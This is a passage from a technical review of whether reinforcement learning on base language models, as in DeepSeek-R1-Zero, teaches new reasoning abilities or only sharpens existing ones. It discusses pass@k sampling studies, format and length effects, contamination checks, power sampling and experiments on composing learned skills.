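The model learns nothing about the answer from a group with no correct attempt, so the base model's success rate determines which problems it can learn from at first. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct attempt is the model's pass@8 on that problem, which is 57% at a success rate of 10%, 7.7% at 1% and 0.8% at 0.1%. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, the last figure roughly doubles. DeepSeek's run went through the training problems 1.6 times, which is about 26 attempts per problem. At a constant success rate of 0.1%, the model would have produced a correct attempt on only about one problem in 40.

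Success rates change during training. Training on easier problems can make harder ones solvable, and a problem that gave no signal early on may give one later. But the process needs a starting point, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method depended on a base model that was already a decent guesser.

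Pretraining loss is a poor guide to whether a base model meets this condition, because two models with almost the same average loss can differ greatly in how often they write a correct solution. If their success rates were 10% and 0.1%, the first would get a training signal from more than half of its groups and the second from fewer than one in a hundred.

The format reward lets a model learn the format even from problems it never solves. If no attempt in a group is correct but only some use the required tags, the total rewards still differ, and training makes the tags more likely.

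### Format, length and execution

The 62-point rise on AIME may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form, to reason for longer before answering, or to carry out its steps more reliably.

A base model's score can depend heavily on the format of the prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models with different templates, the fixed text placed around a question. With the same weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model with extra training in mathematics, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question, 26.5% with its developers' template, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. If reinforcement learning began with DeepSeek's template, the measured gain could be very large, but much of it would only restore performance lost because of the template.

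DeepSeek-V3-Base had the opposite problem. Given a bare question, it often continued the text instead of answering, and it was the least likely of the models to answer. DeepSeek's template made it answer more often, so format may account for part of R1-Zero's gain too. DeepSeek-V3's AIME score of 39.2% gives a rough upper limit on that part, because a finished chat model should have no trouble presenting an answer. If R1-Zero handles format no better than V3, format explains at most about 24 of the 62 points, and probably fewer, since V3's post-training also improved its mathematics.

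*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) separates format from correctness more directly. Supervised fine-tuning first taught Qwen3.5-9B-Base to write its solutions in a required executable form. GRPO then made its final answers more accurate while compliance with the format changed little, so better formatting cannot explain much of the gain in accuracy from GRPO.

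The evidence that longer reasoning helps is mostly indirect. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 afterwards, and both accuracy and response length jumped at the change. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the higher limit. But extra tokens alone are not enough. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with answers averaging 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. Voting over 16 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens than R1 did and barely helped. The DeepSeek team's explanation is that the attempts are independent, so a later one cannot correct an earlier one. GPT-4o also has a different base model, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

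Some of the growth in length may have been useless. Liu and colleagues trace it partly to a flaw in how developers usually implement GRPO: they average over the tokens of each attempt. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.38, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, the penalty on each token of the longer attempt is a tenth as large. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to problems that the model solves almost always or almost never. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both the averaging over tokens and the division by the standard deviation. It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and did not reduce accuracy.

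DeepSeek's best-known observation is the "aha moment", when a partly trained R1-Zero stopped partway through an algebra solution to reconsider it. DeepSeek also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training, but responses were getting longer too, so a raw count overstates the change. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "Aha", "wait" and similar phrases on 500 MATH questions before any reinforcement learning. Such passages were more common in R1-Zero, but they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Training therefore amplified a behavior that the base model already had, and that behavior is weak evidence of better reasoning.

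How often a model reflects can also depend on incidental settings. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) applied GRPO to transformers with 4 and 16 million parameters on multiplication. The models came to reflect often, especially on hard problems, when their attempts were sampled at a temperature of 1.25, but seldom did at a temperature of 1.

More reliable execution can produce large gains without any new ideas. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it reaches a correct solution 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) divides mathematical problem solving into planning a sequence of steps, executing them and verifying the result. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could plan a solution to most problems in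 a 500-question sample of MATH, and GRPO mainly improved its execution.

That result may not carry over to a model 400 times as large on harder problems, where finding a plan is often the hard part. Length and execution also overlap, because a model that uses its extra tokens to check a calculation also executes it more reliably. The published evidence therefore limits how much of the gain can come from format, but it doesn't show how much of the rest comes from length and how much from execution.

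### What the base model had already seen

One objection to R1-Zero is that its base model had already learned to reason from text written by other models. The DeepSeek team partly concede this. They say they pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the model to much written reasoning, which is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

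To test whether such exposure was necessary, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gains therefore could not have come from copying o1 or its successors, but worked solutions by people or earlier chat models may have helped, since any base model trained on the web has probably seen some.

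DeepSeek also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe did not need such examples.

The base model may also have seen the test questions during training. AIME 2024 took place early that year, and the base model's training data run to July. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which presents a published critique of the *Nature* article, criticizes DeepSeek for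 not being open enough about its training data, which others would need to repeat the check.

Contests held after the cut-off provide better evidence. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and V3 scored 43.2%. On AIME 2025, R1 scored 75% and V3 about 22%. Memorised answers could not have produced these gaps, although familiar types of problem may have helped all three models.

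The two objections affect different claims. If the base model had seen the test problems, part of the gain might not be real. If it had only seen other people's or models' reasoning, the gain is real, but reinforcement learning deserves less credit for inventing the methods. Even then, pretraining loss did not predict the gain, because V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, with the same exposure, and scored 39 points apart on AIME.

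### Replications on smaller models

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but responses grew longer and more repetitive, and AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The same recipe worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and the team concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model works only if the model is large enough.

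Later results, including DeepSeek's own with Qwen2-Math-7B, show that size is not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 chips, using moderately hard to hard MATH problems. With the same template before and after training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Part of the reason may be that its pretraining data included questions and answers from chat models, which they suspect because it scored highly on questions given without a template. If so, the base model already had some of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also tested whether base models solve enough questions for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. They gave six models, ranging from 1.5 to 685 billion parameters by the paper's count, eight attempts at each of 500 MATH questions. All six solved enough, and the Qwen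 models did best, ahead of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps. This was well below both R1-Zero's score and the 72.6% that the same base model reached when trained to imitate R1's answers.

Outside text the gains have been smaller. *SFT or RL?* (2025) applied GRPO without supervised fine-tuning to models that work with both images and text, and two 7B models improved from an average of 34.5% to 36.5%. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that responses grew longer during training only if the length limit was high enough, which in that experiment meant 700 tokens. In the multiplication experiments with very small transformers, GRPO improved accuracy on hard problems of the kind seen in training but made almost no difference on problems outside that range.

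## Sampling tests of whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning may have raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score by teaching the model to solve problems that its base model could not, or by making it reliable on problems that the base model already solved occasionally. Either change would raise a single-attempt score, so researchers have tried to distinguish them by giving base models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. On mathematics and programming benchmarks, the base models eventually solve most of the problems that the trained models solve.

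### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and sampling settings. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They added two stronger models trained with variants of GRPO, Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO model and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

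With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher, by almost 30 points in the best case. With more attempts, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook the trained models' scores on every benchmark, at between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

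Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, of which only one was new. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently but leaves it bounded by what its base model can already do. (Distillation was different, since a student of DeepSeek-R1 solved more than its base model.)

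Some of their figures show the base and trained models close to tied, rather than the base model clearly ahead. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, the base model solved 69.1% of 821 held-out competition problems within 256 attempts, and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, all six trained models finished slightly ahead of the base. A clear loss appeared only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The evidence that training enabled the model to solve few new problems is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it made the model unable to solve some it could solve before.

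### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model is tested on 100 problems. It solves 50 of them, each on 10% of its attempts, and never solves the rest. After training, it solves 40 of those 50, each on 90% of its attempts, but no longer solves the other ten.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 17% | 41% | 50% |
| Trained model | 36% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

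The trained model is seven times as accurate with one attempt, yet the base model overtakes it at k = 16. The curves cross only because the trained model lost ten problems. If it had kept all 50 and solved each on 72% of its attempts, it would have scored the same 36% at k = 1, and the curves would have met at 50% without crossing. A crossing suggests that training caused a net loss of solvable problems, while curves that only meet suggest no net gain.

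The model may still be able to solve a lost problem, but only rarely. If its success rate on each of those ten problems fell from 10% to 0.1%, it would solve fewer than one of them on average with 64 attempts per problem, but nearly all of them with 5,000.

GRPO can cause such losses. When the base model rarely solves a problem, training seldom has a correct attempt to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes which approaches the model uses, and the one that produced the rare solution may disappear. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, after training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, the base model began its answer in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in 3.2. But lack of variety may not be the whole cause. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its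 output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k more as k grows. On AIME, 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right answer on 64% of problems. Models do not guess uniformly, but luck probably helps the base model more, because its answers vary more. Zhang and colleagues counted 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts by their base model and 8.0 by the trained model.

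Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that rare successes might be lucky guesses, and read the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and it produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also had 25 such problems and produced a sound solution for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had rare successes on seven of these, and excluding one ambiguous case, five of the six included sound reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six. These checks show that base models do sometimes reason their way to correct answers on hard problems, but six AIME problems are too few to compare the two models.

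Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language model to check far more solutions. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, works like pass@k, except that an attempt counts only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters.

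Measured by ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data cutoff. On MATH500 and AMC 2023 the difference was small because the base model soon found sound solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

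Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

which is positive whenever α is greater than β. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more frequent. But if p is zero, there is no sound attempt to reward, so the theorem does not explain how a model could acquire reasoning that its base model never produces.

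The judge is the weak point in the experiment. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, and the gap remained whether they required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. Repetition reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, so a judge that requires every step to be written out would favour the trained model, whose solutions are more explicit. Lucky answers can't explain the crossings in programming, where an attempt must pass a set of tests. Correct answers reached through wrong reasoning probably account for part of the base model's recovery on AIME, and much less of it elsewhere.

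### Longer training

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In 2025, the ProRL project at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a prolonged version of GRPO. To keep the model exploring, the team penalised it for moving away from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. The team reported that this expanded what the model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the team also suggested that earlier runs had covered a single field, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration began.

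Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with many more attempts per problem: 4,096 or 8,192 on mathematics, 1,024 or 2,048 on most other subjects, and up to 16,384 on the Reasoning Gym puzzle collection. Four of the team had co-written ProRL. The researchers sorted each problem by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither solved it at least once.

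| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost in training | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

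Every model lost more solvable problems than it gained. In some tests, training greatly improved accuracy on single attempts without making any new problems solvable. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right on 96% of single attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

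When a problem is near the limit of what the sampling can detect, chance decides which model solves it, so even two identical models would show some gains and losses, in about equal numbers. Chance could easily produce the 23 losses and 16 gains for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but the 175 losses and 48 gains for version 2 of ProRL are far from equal. The starting models also solved more problems than they missed, which left more room for losses than for gains. Version 2 of ProRL lost 6.8% of the 2,563 problems that its starting model solved and gained 5.7% of the other 841.

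Some of the gains look real. On three Reasoning Gym puzzles, version 1 of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts, and 39 of version 2's 48 new problems were outside mathematics. This fits ProRL's argument that there is more room to expand where the starting model is less well trained. However, the comparison is weak evidence about base models, because ProRL started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues also found that expansion could be temporary. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, the number of solvable problems rose partway through training but ended below where it began.

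A separate experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning using DAPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored higher, at 66.9% against 55.2%. Post-training on these problems therefore does not necessarily cause the narrowing.

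### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the learning signal that GRPO lacks on problems a model never solves. They ran a three-stage cycle three times. First, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. Next, they chose 20 problems near that limit, ten that the model rarely solved and ten that it had not solved at all, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

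The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five starting models and three benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500), while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed on 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

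This is the largest expansion in any of these studies, but it does not show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because each cycle began with solutions from a teacher. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without GRPO, so it can't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of GRPO.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, solved no AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts, which is less than 256 random guesses would achieve. A capable model that scores this low has probably run out of space or failed to state its answer in the expected form, and the curriculum may have fixed some of that. The published percentages and problem counts also disagree for three of the five models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,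 the percentages imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the reported count is 86. The study gives some evidence that a little outside help can let a model solve problems it otherwise could not, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Sharpening a base model without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better answers more frequent, sampling differently from the base model should give a similar improvement. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which needs no training and never checks whether an answer is correct. Power sampling aims to draw each complete answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability the base model gives to x and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

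Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token answers. Suppose a model gives the answers "ab", "ba" and "bb" relative probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total for each first token, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 for "b", so it favours "b". Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for "b", so it favours "a", which leads to the single most likely answer. In reasoning, power sampling therefore favours a step with one very promising continuation over a step with many mediocre ones.

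Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios between probabilities are known. The model writes its answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from that position on. The algorithm then replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability

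min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)])

where q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some texts more often than others. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N rewrites per block, the model generates about NT²/(4B) tokens, so the total grows with the square of the answer's length. Karan and Du estimate that an average answer of 679 tokens requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their formula is an approximation for long answers, and adding up the four blocks directly gives nearly 14 times as many. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

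The table shows their accuracy for two base models. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and the GRPO models trained only on mathematics.

| Base model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
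| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29 points, and power sampling raised it by 25. With several attempts per problem, power sampling did better than GRPO, and with many attempts it matched the base model, so it did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve. This is good evidence that a base model's probabilities already favour sound solutions on problems of moderate difficulty. But a low temperature alone raised the score by 19 points, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning on this benchmark comes from sampling less randomly.

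The result did not hold on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, about the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while the GRPO-trained model scored 23.1%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token, and the trained model scored 22.9%. Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from GRPO, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured gains against a low-temperature baseline.

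The failure on AIME may be due to the sampler rather than the idea of sharpening. Ten rewrites per block may be too few for long answers. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%, and models assign high probability to repetitive text. Either way, no one has yet reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning on hard competition problems by sharpening alone.

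Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They had the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, and then letting it write the rest unaided recovered 35% of the gain.

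Their result weakens one of the arguments for a ceiling. Yue and colleagues found that a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems had low perplexity under its base model, and they took this as evidence that the base model was already likely to write such solutions. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when the full solution is very unlikely. If the base model gave 96% of the tokens a probability of 1 and each of the others a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be about 1.1. A 6,000-token answer would then contain 240 of the unlikely tokens, and the chance of writing that exact answer would be one in 10²⁴⁰. The chance of writing some equally good solution is far higher, because most of the differences between the two models are matters of wording, but low perplexity does not show that this chance is high enough to matter.

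### What repeated sampling can establish

Success at large k is a weak kind of ability because it is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. When the answers can't be checked, the usual substitute is to take the most common one, which fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 attempts by the base model included the right answer to 36.7% of AIME 2024 problems, but the most common answer was right on only 16.7%. The trained model scored 23.1% with a single attempt. A model that reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally is much more capable, even if the set of problems it can solve stays the same.

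The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task needs 300 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct errors. It completes the task about once in five million attempts, and its score at k = 1,024 is 0.02%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99.9%, the model succeeds on 74% of single attempts. The trained model needs no new kind of step to do this, yet the task would count as a new ability in a sampling test. In Karan and Du's experiments, answers on MATH500 averaged only 600 to 700 tokens. Base models catch up on such problems partly because the problems are short, so they may not catch up on tasks that take hours of work.

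Sampling also cannot show that a model is unable to solve a problem. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite answer, a positive probability. (Some common sampling settings reduce the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but the model itself does not.) If n attempts all fail, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,024 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. When the trained model solves a problem that the base model does not, the base model's success rate may have been zero or one in 100,000, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have more control over what the base model could have learned when they build tasks from known components.

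Solving a problem at some k is also not enough to show that a base model has an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. By that standard, every model would have every ability. They reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is affordable. This is reasonable, but it makes the boundary of a model's abilities depend on the price of computation.

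Zhang and colleagues found another reason not to treat a trained model's own pass@k as the full value of its training. With 256 attempts per problem, their base model solved 61.6% of AIME problems and their trained model solved 61.4%, which would usually be taken to mean that training added nothing. When the trained model's choices replaced 4% of the base model's tokens, the base model solved 67.5%. This is a statistically significant improvement over the trained model, but falls just short of significance over the base model alone. The trained model's choices can therefore help on problems that the trained model itself no longer solves.

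### What remains of the ceiling claim

These experiments do not show that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base model. With unlimited attempts, the base model can do anything, so there is no limit to exceed. With a fixed number of attempts, there are exceptions, such as the three puzzles on which ProRL stayed ahead.

There is good evidence that, on mathematics and programming problems with short solutions and in models with up to 32 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves success on problems that the starting model can already solve within a few hundred or a few thousand attempts. It enables the model to solve few other problems, and long training on a narrow set of problems can leave it unable to solve some that it could solve before.

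Even the narrower claim is of limited use for forecasting, because the limit is far above the scores models reached after reinforcement learning. On the held-out competition problems in Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% with one attempt per problem and 69.1% with 256. Versions trained with reinforcement learning solved between 24% and 28% with one attempt. Knowing that the one-attempt score should stay below 69% would not have helped predict whether it would reach 15%, 28% or 60%. None of these studies compared base models that differed only in pretraining loss, so they do not show whether a lower loss would raise the limit.

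## Learning to combine skills the base model already has

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, researchers cannot say for certain what the base model had already learned, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. They can avoid this problem by building a task from operations they invented. They then know which operations the model has been trained on, whether it has seen them together, and how reliably it performs each one alone. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and so to solve problems it could not solve before. They also show that this often fails, usually because the model never produces a complete solution for training to reward.

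### Functions taught one at a time

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or deleting adjacent repeated letters. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what it did from its name. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, in two stages.

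In the first stage, the model was shown the code of a single function and worked out its output for a given string. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, the model practised, again without the code, on problems such as func_2(func_16(x)), which means applying func_16 and then func_2. It earned a reward only for the right final string. The test problems combined functions left out of the second stage, so the model had learned each function but had never practised combining it with others.

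For comparison, one copy of the model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions only. Another trained on the same two-function problems by rejection fine-tuning, which samples attempts from the model, discards the wrong ones, fine-tunes on the rest and repeats.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
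| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it had applied two functions in turn, with independent errors, it would have scored about 81% on pairs. It scored less than 25%, so its main difficulty was combining the functions. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems. More than half of this model's answers ignored the composition, for example by working out only one of the functions, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in computing a single function. It also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, twice the depth it had trained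 on.

Rejection fine-tuning may have done so much worse because the model learns only from its successes, while reinforcement learning also makes failed approaches less likely. But the two methods differ in other ways too, such as how often the model writes fresh attempts, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Other studies have found a similar difference. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, pretrained a transformer from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model at first and then levelled off, while with reinforcement learning the model went on to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.5% on the zero-shot test after supervised training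 on combined tasks, and 36.9% after supervised training on the separate skills followed by reinforcement learning on combinations.

Yuan and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute over whether base models catch up with trained ones when given many attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five functions it widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. Yuan and colleagues suggest that base models catch up on ordinary benchmarks because they could already solve most of the problems there, so training did not need to add much that was new.

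Some of what the model learned carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on the string task alone, including pairs, raised this to 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

Llama had certainly read nested function calls in ordinary code, so reinforcement learning taught it to combine these particular functions, not the general idea of nesting. The first training stage may even have taught it to stop after one function, since all 116,000 examples required only one. Reinforcement learning would then have partly restored an old habit. Before reinforcement learning, the model also solved about 5% of three-function problems, so it must have made some correct attempts to reward on the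 easier problems used for training.

### When no complete solution appears

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result and acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. The problems chained together several small calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), each using the result of the one before. When supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. When fine-tuning had included only single calculations, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation on its own.

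Qu offers an explanation in *Primitives and Paths*, based on two measurements made before reinforcement learning begins. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, in practice its pass@k at the largest affordable k. Primitive coverage is how well it performs the component skills when someone else decides which one comes next. If qⱼ is its success rate on the j-th skill, given the right intermediate result and told what to do with it, then the coverage of problem x is

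c(x) = minⱼ qⱼ(x)

so a problem that needs three skills, which the model performs 99%, 97% and 40% of the time, has a coverage of 40%.

A small task shows how the two measurements work together. Operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. Qu calls a model that can perform F but has never learned G acquisition-limited, because it must be taught G before reinforcement learning can help much. A model that performs F and G perfectly, but never completes both in one solution, is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning can help it only if a complete solution occasionally appears. A model that already solves such problems some of the time is in the amplification regime, and training only has to make its successes more frequent.

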